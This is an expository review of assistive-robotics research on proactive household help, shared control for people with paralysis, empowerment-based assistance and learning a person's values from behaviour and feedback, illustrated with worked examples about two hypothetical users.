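| Program | Net saved, language-model resident | Perturbed, language-model resident | Net saved, scripted resident | Perturbed, scripted resident |
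|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Robot that knows the future | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

With the language-model resident, STREAK created about 160 extra moves for every 100 the resident would have made alone. GAP reduced her work in both conditions, and its results varied little between households. It also did far better than a language model that predicted the resident's next moves from up to two weeks of her history, so its advantage doesn't come only from using a language model.

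Patel and Chernova do not specify how much extra effort the perturbed moves cause, which determines whether a saving of 17.7% is worthwhile. If looking for a misplaced bowl takes Ana more extra effort than about one and a half ordinary moves, GAP has no net benefit with the language-model resident. With the scripted resident, the limit is about three moves.

Most of GAP's help was also for tasks that the resident had already begun, and this help was more reliable than its preparation for later goals. With the language-model resident, preparation made up 25.3% of GAP's actions, and 53% of the preparatory actions were correct, compared with 62% of its actions for current goals. With the scripted resident, preparation made up 32.8% of its actions, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 80% for current goals.

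These tests all took place in three simulated households, and Patel and Chernova call for studies with real users to check the language-model resident. Its instructions were to minimise effort and to undo the robot's actions only if leaving them would cause harm, whereas Ana might put a bowl back just because she likes it where it was.

### Learning about one person in a few days

SLaTe-PRO needs two months of records, and Ana would probably want help sooner. Two recent systems start with models that already have general knowledge of household activities and add a written record of details specific to the user.

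*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* gives a robot a memory that describes a routine as a series of phases. For each phase, the memory lists the cues the robot should look for, the help it should give, and the events that lead to the next phase. The phases matter because the robot should respond to an empty bowl by bringing cereal before breakfast but by clearing up afterwards. About once a second, a vision-language model reads the memory and recent camera images, and either names a task or does nothing. At the end of the day, the same model takes about a minute to review the video and any feedback, and then edits the memory. If the user had to get the milk after pouring the cereal, the model can add a rule that the robot should bring milk at that point.

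The researchers recorded one person's desk routine on five days, for about four minutes a day, and decided what help was appropriate in each second of video. Between the first and fifth days, the delay before the program proposed the right task fell from about 5 seconds to 1. Memory helped most when it was hard to tell from the scene what the person wanted. On the fifth day, the F1 score for bringing milk was 0.75 with the memory and 0.01 without it. For throwing away a used wipe, where the need is visible, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. When the person switched to a routine with vitamins instead of cereal, predictions were at first worse with the old memory than with none. A single update at the end of the day largely corrected this.

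The program also became more likely to act when it shouldn't. On the first day, it correctly did nothing in 90% of the seconds when no help was appropriate, but by the fifth day this had fallen to 74%. Some of these mistakes happened when the person briefly handled a familiar object without going on to the usual next step. Because the videos were fixed, the test couldn't show whether such mistakes would compound. In a separate test, the robot arm brought the cereal in 9 of 10 attempts but the milk in only 3 of 10.

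In *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the robot learns what kind of person it is helping. A language model simulates people with different jobs, habits and personality scores. Every hour from 9 am to 9 pm, each simulated person chooses an intention, such as cleaning the living room, and divides it into tasks. The robot watches the first task and must infer the others. At the end of the day, it receives feedback and updates a written profile of the person's traits and habits. From then on, a vision-language model generates many possible intentions, and a second model keeps those that fit the profile, the time and what the person has already done. The robot then chooses tasks the same way.

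After five days with one person in one home, the robot's success rate, a form of F1, was 0.505, only slightly higher than the 0.481 it reached without a profile of the person's traits. The profile made a much bigger difference when the robot alternated between three people in the same home, where leaving it out reduced the rate from 0.439 to 0.239. It seems to have helped mainly by distinguishing one person from another, which Ana's robot would need to do only when her sister comes to stay.

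What the robot learned about a person also helped it in a new home. Experience with the same person elsewhere raised its success rate in an unfamiliar home from 0.269 to 0.465. Experience with three other people helped less, raising its success rate with a new person from 0.258 to 0.343. Ana's robot could therefore learn something from other households, but it would still have to learn most of her habits from her.

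Six real people also took part. In one test they recorded their intentions for five days, and in another they took the simulated person's place and typed their choices. With one person in one home, the success rates were 0.498 and 0.488, close to the result with simulated people. This suggests the robot can learn from real people's habits, but none of the six lived with a robot. COOPERA's robot also has to see the first task before it can help with the rest. Ma and colleagues leave preparation, such as arranging the house before the day starts, to future work.

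## Leaving the choice with the person

If a robot puts a bowl on the wrong shelf, Ana can carry it back, even if that tires her. Her neighbour Marek cannot move his arms. He eats and drinks with a robot arm mounted on his wheelchair, and steers the arm with a small joystick under his chin. If the robot mispredicts which mug he wants and picks up the wrong one, he has to steer the arm back to the table, open the gripper and start again.

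The harm a mistake can do is one reason to leave the choice with Marek. Another is that he already knows what he wants, and while he is steering he can correct a movement before the tea spills. Because he depends on other people for almost everything physical, picking up the mug himself may also matter as much to him as drinking from it. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, cite research in which people with physical disabilities strongly wished for time alone, and a study of people with spinal cord injuries in which those who controlled a robot arm manually were significantly more satisfied.

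Steering every movement is hard work, though. The robot's hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, while an ordinary joystick has only two axes, so Marek has to keep switching modes, for example from moving the hand across the table to raising it. Goldau and colleagues note that this switching makes tasks take longer. Shared control is meant to reduce the work while leaving the decision to him.

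### What the joystick reveals

The robot can treat each push of the joystick as evidence about the person's goal. Suppose two mugs stand 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that Marek wants each mug. Marek then pushes forward and slightly left, which he would do with a probability of 0.3 if he wanted the left mug and 0.2 if he wanted the right one. Using Bayes' rule, the robot updates its probabilities to 0.6 for the left mug and 0.4 for the right.

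If he repeats the push three times, and the robot treats each push as separate evidence, its estimate of the probability that he wants the left mug rises to 0.69, then 0.77, then 0.84. By then the hand may have covered much of the distance. Shared-control methods differ in what the robot does in the meantime.

### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed a general framework called policy blending and showed that earlier methods fit into it. The robot predicts the person's goal, works out how it would move there, and mixes that movement with the person's own command:

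motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

Here α (alpha) is the robot's share of control, from 0, where the person does everything, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose Marek's push would move the hand forward at 2 cm per second and left at 1, while the robot would move it forward at 4 and left at 1 to reach the left mug. With α at 0.5, the hand moves forward at 3 and left at 1. It reaches the mug sooner than it would with Marek's push alone, and still moves roughly in the direction he chose.

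A common rule is to raise α as the robot becomes more confident. If it helps only when its belief in one goal is above 0.8, Marek gets no help until his fourth push. A lower threshold brings help sooner but increases the risk of helping with the wrong goal. Suppose he wants the mug on the right while the robot, with α at 0.5, is heading for the one on the left. To move the hand straight to his mug, he has to push three times as far to the right as he would if he were steering alone. People can overcome this kind of interference, though it takes extra work. In one experiment outside the laboratory, they managed to pick up a cup even though the "assistance" was pulling the robot away from it.

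How much help people like depends on the situation. According to *Assistive Teleoperation*, people preferred a robot that took over strongly when a task was very hard to control directly, and one that held back when its prediction was wrong. On easy tasks, some people liked the small gain in efficiency, while others wanted to stay in control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude from a user study that α, the weight given to the robot's input, should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the individual.

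One way to allow for individual differences is to let people set the amount of help themselves. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, tried this in a pilot study with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. All the participants were able to settle on a form of assistance. The researchers didn't need a formula for good help because they relied on each person's own judgement.

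A high probability is also a poor measure of confidence, because the real goal may be missing from the robot's list, as when Ana turned left to open a window. Suppose Marek is steering towards a sugar bowl far to the left, but the robot's list contains only the two mugs. His push has a probability of 0.02 if he wants the left mug and 0.002 if he wants the right one. The robot therefore assigns the left mug a probability of 0.91, although neither mug explains the push well. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) addresses this by estimating a separate β for each goal, as a measure of how well the person's movements fit that goal. If even the best goal fits badly, the robot leaves more of the control with the person.

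A home offers far more than two possible goals, so a robot also needs a way to decide which ones to consider. The program in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) selects a small set of likely goals for the current scene, infers which one the person has, and turns that goal into arm movements. It can change the set from moment to moment, so it could add the sugar bowl once the hand passes the mugs. The person's input can still override the assistance.

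Blending is still used for other purposes too. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), people take over from a robot to teach it, and the robot gives up more control when their command differs from its own, when they push hard, or when it is uncertain. It sets the balance of control separately for sideways movement, height and rotation, and changes it gradually so people have time to react. With a rule like this, Marek's robot would yield when he pushed against it, so he wouldn't have to cancel out its command.

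### Helping with both goals at once

At a belief of 0.6, a cautious blending robot does nothing, although both mugs are ahead and moving forward would help with either. Hindsight optimization, which roboticists introduced in 2015, takes advantage of this. Just as Ana's robot could fill the kettle for either tea or soup, the robot chooses the movement with the highest expected value across all the goals:

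expected value of a movement = sum over goals of P(goal) × value of the movement for that goal

To save computation, the method calculates the value of each movement as if the robot will learn the goal immediately afterwards, much like the method that learned from Ana's pushes. For the two mugs, a simple way to value a 10 cm movement is by how much closer it brings the hand to each mug.

| Movement (10 cm) | Closer to left mug | Closer to right mug | Expected value (beliefs 0.6 and 0.4) |
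|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 9.6 cm | 9.6 cm | 9.6 cm |
| Directly towards the left mug | 10.0 cm | 8.5 cm | 9.4 cm |
| Directly towards the right mug | 8.5 cm | 10.0 cm | 9.1 cm |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving straight ahead is the best of these four options, and it leaves the choice of mug open. Heading directly for the left mug becomes better once the robot's belief that Marek wants that mug passes about 0.74. The robot can therefore help from Marek's first push, while the blending robot with a threshold of 0.8 waits for his fourth.

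The advantage lasts only while the paths to the mugs run close together. If the hand is already level with the mugs, moving it 10 cm left brings it 10 cm closer to one and takes it 10 cm further from the other. If the robot gives the left mug a probability of 0.6 and the right mug 0.4, moving left has an expected gain of 2 cm, so by this measure the robot would go left despite a 40% chance of being wrong. Because the robot assumes it will soon know Marek's goal, it also has no reason to pause and see what he does next.

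The method's developers compared it with blending in a user study. People finished their tasks faster and with less input using their method, but were divided in their ratings of the two systems and described a trade-off between staying in control and finishing quickly. Speed alone is therefore not enough to determine which method would suit Marek.

Results from a home also suggest that the benefit of shared control depends on the task. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a mobile robot controlled by electrical signals from a person's muscles. By the last day, tasks took less time with shared control than with unaided steering. Shared control also had a higher usability rating and a similar workload. It saved the most time on trips through several rooms and in lining the robot up with distant objects. At close range,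 where the user could see the object well, unaided steering was sometimes just as fast. Practice also made unaided steering much more efficient, so a comparison on the first day alone could have overstated the value of the robot's help.

### Suggesting a movement and waiting

Adaptive control changes what the joystick does, whereas blending and hindsight optimization change where the hand goes. The program works out which movements are most likely to be useful in the current situation and assigns them to the few directions the person's input device offers. When the hand is near a mug, for example, pushing forward might move the hand along a curve that also turns the gripper to fit the handle. Marek would see an arrow showing the suggested movement. He could follow it or switch to another suggestion, and he would not have to change modes for every turn and tilt.

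In an earlier two-dimensional simulation, people worked faster with this kind of control than with manual controls, but they found it complex. Goldau and colleagues tested a three-dimensional version on a real arm with 24 wheelchair users aged 19 to 68, recruited at a rehabilitation and care trade fair in Düsseldorf. Twenty had limited use of their arms and hands, and three had none. Sixteen started with head movements picked up by smart glasses, and eight with a joystick. Sixteen of the 24 also tried large buttons they could press with any part of the body. After one training trial, participants had to move a box-shaped object from a shelf to a basket in up to four measured trials with their first device.

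All participants completed the task, and times did not differ significantly between the devices. Most found the control strenuous at first but easier after some practice. They often didn't know what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, and curved movements and rotations were especially hard to interpret. Some wanted manual control as well as the suggestions, and others wanted the system to show which object it was aiming for. People who had used a robot arm before struggled to transfer their skills because the directions were no longer fixed.

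Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how much automation they would like, from 0 (none) to 10 (a fully autonomous robot). The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they wanted to remain independent of technical devices, but they agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential.

These answers come from people in a situation like Marek's, so they are more relevant than students' preferences. They are still only stated preferences, because no participant used a fully autonomous or purely manual arm during the study and they had to imagine both. The program also had the objects' positions in advance, which it would not have for the mugs on Marek's table. And someone who enjoys steering for an hour at a fair may feel differently about doing it at every meal.

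*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) measures people's sense of agency directly. In *GRACE* (2025), the robot leaves people more to do by adapting handovers to the movements each person can still make.

### Helping without guessing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end or move the objects so the person can get there unaided. Clearing the hallway helps wherever the person is going, so the robot may not need to infer a destination. Du and colleagues propose that the robot should increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions control what happens next.

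Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about future states:

empowerment = maximum of [uncertainty about the future state − uncertainty left once the actions are known]

The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between the available actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Suppose Marek is in a hallway with doors to four rooms. He can reach four states, so his empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a box blocks two of the doors, trying either one leaves him in the hallway. He can now reach only three states, the two open rooms and the hallway, so his empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. A robot that moves the box raises his empowerment back to 2 bits without knowing which room he wants.

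Opening a door does not always increase a person's empowerment. In an example from Du and colleagues, one door is too small for the person and another leads somewhere they can already reach, so opening either would give them nowhere new to go.

They first compared this approach with goal inference in a simulation. Blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre or a corner of a grid, and a helper could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

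| What the helper did | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (2.6) | 100% (4.4) |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.5) |
| Treated every space as a possible goal | 50% (2.3) | 90% (4.4) |
| Increased empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.2) |

If the helper has a short list of possible goals that includes the right one, inferring the goal is as reliable as increasing the person's empowerment, and faster. With a bad list or a very long one, the helper sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then stopped next to the block and gave no further evidence about the goal, so the helper never detected its mistake. A helper that increases empowerment would have moved the block, because the block reduced the number of places the person could go.

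Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The spacecraft is hard to control, and most beginners crash. A copilot program could change the player's commands but was not given the flags' location. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the copilot instead simulated ten random continuations from the current position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained to favor this variety and 50 with one trained without it.

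People landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. The empowerment copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, which left players freer to steer it towards the flags. Players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the game easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their control over the craft higher (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of questions asked. The study compared two versions of the same learning method, so it doesn't show that empowerment beats a good method of goal inference with real people.

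### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random continuations become less useful as the number of possible situations grows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces them with neural networks that learn from experience. The paper also changes the definition. Effective empowerment measures the information carried by the actions the person actually takes, instead of the most that any choice of actions could carry. The networks estimate how likely a future state is with and without knowledge of the person's latest action, and the robot's reward is the difference:

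reward = log P(future state | situation, person's action) − log P(future state | situation)

Suppose that when Marek pushes left, he has a 0.8 chance of soon holding the left mug. If the robot didn't know which way he had pushed, it would put the chance at 0.4. The reward is then log₂(0.8 / 0.4), or 1 bit. Now suppose the robot grabs the left mug whatever he does. Both probabilities are 1, and the reward is 0, even if that was the mug he wanted. This objective therefore favours help that depends on Marek's input.

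More influence isn't the same as getting what one wants, so the paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and the person's reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here β has its usual meaning, and e is about 2.718. For a given β, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof applies when the robot looks far enough ahead and every state is eventually reachable. It also averages over rewards spread evenly across all possible states. Marek's wishes aren't spread evenly, since he is far more likely to want a mug in his hand than under the table. The guarantee is about the average over people with every possible aim, so we can infer little from it about him in particular.

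The experiments used the grid of blocks and *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a helper passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated person. On the grid with two blocks, the new method and Du and colleagues' method reached similar scores. With more blocks, the older one did worse than a helper that moved at random. These are the average scores in three *Overcooked* kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
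|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen, beating the random helper by 21% to 40%. Reward inference was barely better than random at best, which makes it too weak a baseline to show that inferring rewards is the worse approach in general. The tests used a program trained to imitate people instead of real people. Earlier researchers had used similar objectives to help people operate robots and other devices, but according to the paper, those methods considered a person's influence over only one time step.

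### When more options are not better

A person often has to give up options to get what they want. A spacecraft has fewer places to go after landing than while hovering. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, their copilot overrode the player and stayed in the air. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant should not try to stop them from having the child.

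Counting reachable states also treats them all as equally worth reaching. If a robot moves ten glasses to where Marek can knock over any of them, he can bring about more outcomes, but he has no use for most of them. To exclude those outcomes, the robot has to know something about what he wants, which brings back part of the problem empowerment was meant to avoid. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In their grid, for example, a helper could act on its guess about the goal and switch to increasing empowerment when the person gets stuck.

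Someone else may lose options as the person gains them. If the robot clears Marek's way by pushing a box in front of the cupboard his carer uses, his empowerment rises and hers falls. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study this in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to increase only the user's empowerment. They measure the harm by comparing the bystander's empowerment with this assistant to that with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions.

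These percentages don't predict how often it would happen in a home. The simulated bystander behaved in a fixed way, whereas Marek's carer would move the box back or complain. Yang and colleagues also found that the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and that a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The robot could also take the carer's empowerment into account, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to Marek's.

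## Whether behaviour and feedback reveal what a person values

A robot can clear Marek's hallway without knowing where he is going, but it needs some idea of which options matter to him. It has to infer this from what he does and says, but very different values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ana takes six seconds to reach for a mug, when most people take two.

| Why the reach is slow | What she wants | What the robot should do |
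|---|---|---|
| She is hesitating | She hasn't decided whether to have tea | Wait |
| Her arm is weak | The mug, as soon as possible | Hand it to her |
| She likes to take her time | To get the mug herself | Leave her alone |

The robot's camera records the same movement in all three cases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is almost trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

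The noisily rational model gives a less artificial example. Say Ana owns a blue mug and a white one, and takes the blue one on 73% of mornings. In the model, this percentage depends only on β multiplied by how much more she values the blue mug.

| β | Value of the blue mug minus the white | Chance that she takes the blue mug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

The top two rows rank the mugs the same way, so mistaking one row for the other does little harm until the robot has to weigh the blue mug against something else, such as the trouble of washing it. In the bottom row, Ana likes the white mug better but tends to pick the one she likes less. Watching her for another hundred mornings would only confirm the 73%, not show which row is right. Researchers rule out the bottom row by requiring β to be positive. That assumption is surely right, but Ana's choices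 provide no evidence for it.

Picking the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour isn't enough for the robot to learn what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the robot can't use simplicity to tell what Ana wants from what she wants to avoid. Some useless explanations are also very short. One is that Ana is perfectly rational and her only aim is to do exactly what she does, which would mean that she spilled her tea on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation would be longer because it would have to describe her mistakes in detail. If the robot assumes nothing about how she plans, whatever it does could turn out at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

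The robot therefore needs some assumptions that don't come from its observations, about what people are likely to want or the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Asking Ana doesn't remove the need for them, since her answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that she understood the question and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that reward learning can work well on well-specified problems. In practice, the assumptions built into a robot need to suit the person it is helping.

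### When the robot has no feature for what matters

A common assumption is that the designer's list of features includes everything the person cares about. If the list leaves out the arm's distance from Ana's face, the robot will misread her pushes. Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights doesn't help, because none of the sets includes a weight for that distance.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot also estimate how well any of its candidates explains what the person did. They use β for this, as Marek's robot could to detect that none of its goals fitted his movements. Here, a low β suggests that the robot's features may be wrong.

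For a push, the robot compares the person's force with the smallest force that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (her force² − smallest force²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ is how much the robot assumes she dislikes effort. Suppose k / 2λ is 1 and the cup's height is the robot's only feature. If Ana pushes down with a force of 5 when 4.8 would have been enough, β is about 0.51. If she pushes sideways with the same force and the cup happens to drop as far as a downward push of 1 would have lowered it, β is about 0.04. Her sideways push was a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so she was probably trying to do something else.

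The robot then converts β into the probability that one of its features explains the push, based on earlier pushes by people whom the researchers had told what to correct. It multiplies the usual correction update by this probability, so if the probability is 0.1, the accidental drop in height has a tenth of its normal effect on the weights.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with 12 people from a university campus, aged 18 to 30. The arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot had no feature for what people had to correct. In those tasks, its final path was significantly closer to the right one when it estimated β than when it kept β fixed. When the robot did have the right feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

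Two results from their experiments with demonstrations show where the method fails. In one, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that. From one starting position, some of their paths happened to stay well clear of a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that those people wanted to protect the laptop. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot could measure. The highest-scoring path dropped straight to the table and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt natural. The robot treated their demonstrations as mistakes and needed several before inferring their aim.

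Even when the method works, it only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, so Ana's robot would still not have learned that she minds the arm near her face. Three papers from 2026 describe methods meant to get this kind of information from the person.

### Asking about what a demonstration left out

A robot can fail to learn whether a person values a feature even when the feature is on its list. If Ana's demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the mug level to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, from May, gives each feature its own β, which measures how much attention the person paid to it. A feature with a weight of zero and a feature with a β of zero produce exactly the same behaviour, so the identification problem recurs on a small scale.

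The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the tilt of the mug hardly changes but the distance to the laptop changes a lot, the person was probably attending only to the tilt. The robot uses simulated demonstrations to judge how much variation counts as a lot. It then tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives distance to the laptop a high β and the other features a low one. For the original demonstrations, it gives distance to the laptop a low β and the other features a high one.

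In the user study, 12 people with an average age of 28.5 guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Under each of three conditions, they demonstrated two tasks three times each. The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the learned reward's performance changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What happened before the new demonstrations | Average change in performance |
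|---|---|
| The robot only asked for them | −0.018 |
| The robot first showed the path it thought was best | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

The gain is statistically significant but small, and it depends on the weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made performance worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanations changed what people attended to. Nearly everyone who heard one said they had emphasised the named feature, while people who had only watched the robot's path often misidentified what the robot had got wrong. Reported workload did not differ significantly. Five people preferred watching the path and five preferred the explanation.

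The study doesn't test the hardest part of the problem. The researchers told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody was truly indifferent to the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature. For cluttered scenes, the simulated version uses a language model to discard features a typical person would consider unnecessary, so the robot might never ask Ana about a concern that few people share.

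### Giving reasons

When Ana says she prefers one motion to another, the robot can also ask her why. If she prefers the low, slow path, a reason such as "it stays away from my face" rules out explanations that the choice alone leaves open. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on both choices and reasons in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. People watched two clips of a simulated vehicle driving off-road around obstacles, chose the better one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network learned to predict the choices and reasons together from 350 of these comparisons, with a tenth held back for checking.

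A new driving program then trained on a mixture of the ordinary task reward and the learned one. Some versions of the reward model had a smoothing penalty, which discourages very large rewards and sudden jumps in reward from one moment to the next. The table gives results for learned-reward weights of 0.1 and 0.2. Success means reaching the goal without a collision. The last column is the share of blind comparisons in which three annotators preferred the resulting driving.

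| What the reward model used | Success (0.1 / 0.2) | Preferred by annotators (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Adding people's reasons to their choices helped a great deal, but smoothing, which contains no information about what anyone values, helped at least as much on both measures. Much of the benefit of reasons may therefore come from reducing overfitting in a network trained on a few hundred answers. However, the vehicle kept the greatest distance from obstacles when the model used both reasons and smoothing, which fits the reasons people gave. Nobody in the study was receiving help from the robot, and people could only tick reasons from a fixed list, so their answers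 could not reveal a concern the designer had overlooked.

### Changing the list of features in words

Free speech avoids the fixed list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, also from October, uses a language model to edit the features themselves and leaves the weights to demonstrations. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the program can make three kinds of edit:

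- It adds a feature if none of the existing ones covers the remark, here the distance to the laptop.
- It generalises a feature that is too narrow, so that the laptop becomes all electronic devices.
- It removes features that don't seem to matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

In a simulated grid world where a remark required all three edits, the method scored 0.99 out of 1. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that started with a long list and only removed features scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the list in one go scored 0.78.

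Twelve people from a university pool then typed corrections to a simulated arm for five rounds with each method, and new objects appeared between rounds. They rated the full method significantly higher on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unwanted side effects than the method that only added features. Compared with the method that only removed features, the difference was significant only for understanding intent. Here too, the researchers had chosen the preference beforehand.

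The language model supplies the outside assumption here, roughly that Ana means what most people would mean. According to the paper, this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. If Ana says "keep away from the blue bowl" because her hearing aid is in it, the program might learn to avoid fragile crockery and keep knocking into the box where she keeps the spare. The program also doesn't learn from remarks about degree. If she says "even further from the laptop", it identifies the laptop as something that matters, which it had already done, but doesn't change the weight it gives the laptop.

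### Tremor, fatigue, pain and memory loss

The noisily rational model treats errors as random and centred on what the person wants. Errors caused by tremor come closest to fitting this assumption. In the earlier example, Ana chose the low path over the high one, and the robot's belief in her weights rose from 0.5 to 0.81. If her hand shakes so much that she presses the wrong button one time in five, the belief should rise only to about 0.69. A robot that doesn't account for the tremor gains confidence too quickly, but further questions should still lead it to the right answer.

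Pain biases every choice in the same direction. Suppose Ana values her favourite mug, which is on the top shelf, 2 points more than the one on the counter, but the pain of reaching for it outweighs this, at 3 points. She usually takes the mug on the counter. A robot with no feature for pain infers that she likes that mug better, and becomes more certain each morning she takes it. It will then bring her the mug on the counter, although it could have brought her favourite without causing her any pain.

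Fatigue changes the errors over the day. If Ana stops correcting the robot in the evening because she is tired, a robot that treats silence as approval will learn that she likes whatever it does then. Memory loss can keep people from doing things they care about, so someone who forgets her pills three times a week may value them as much as someone who never misses one.

The remedy for missing features could make matters worse for some people. A shaky or weak push is often inefficient, so the robot would give it a low β and learn little from it. Bobu and colleagues' method would need recalibrating on Ana's own pushes, and someone would have to know what she meant by each.

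These are predictions from the model. Neither Bobu and colleagues nor the three papers from 2026 set out to test their methods on people with tremor, chronic pain or memory loss. The evidence from people with severe impairments mostly concerns how to get information from them, as with the wheelchair users who tried adaptive control. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that muscle and brain signals recorded through the skin carry little information even after long training, and that fatigue makes a person's intention harder to infer from them. It adds that users differ in reaction time, precision, strength and how much help they want.

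*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) asks people with paralysis to describe in their own words how fast a robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them, rather than inferring these preferences from movement. Participants' average score for independence in movement was 48.1 out of 91. They watched videos of a mobile robot, its arm controlled by a hidden operator, preparing a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The participants are a much closer match to Marek than a campus sample would be. However, they had to be comfortable giving feedback in speech, text or a similar form, and the study left out feeding and handing over objects, where mistakes matter most.

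Some researchers use stand-ins for patients. In *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (2025), a participant wearing an elastic band played the patient. A band can restrict movement, but it can't reproduce how a person in pain plans around the pain.

### When there is no settled ranking to find

All these methods assume that Ana has weights for the robot to discover, but results from psychology make this doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. If the robot asks Ana whether it should check on her more or less often than every ten minutes, she may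 settle on a shorter interval than if it had asked about every two hours. Neither answer is obviously her true preference, and the robot's question has partly created whichever one it stores.

This goes further than the identification problem, which is whether anyone could find a person's true reward function, assuming one exists. It also supports Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues' view that people construct preferences from reasons. In another study that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. One could call their first answer a mistake, or say they had no settled view until they thought about it.

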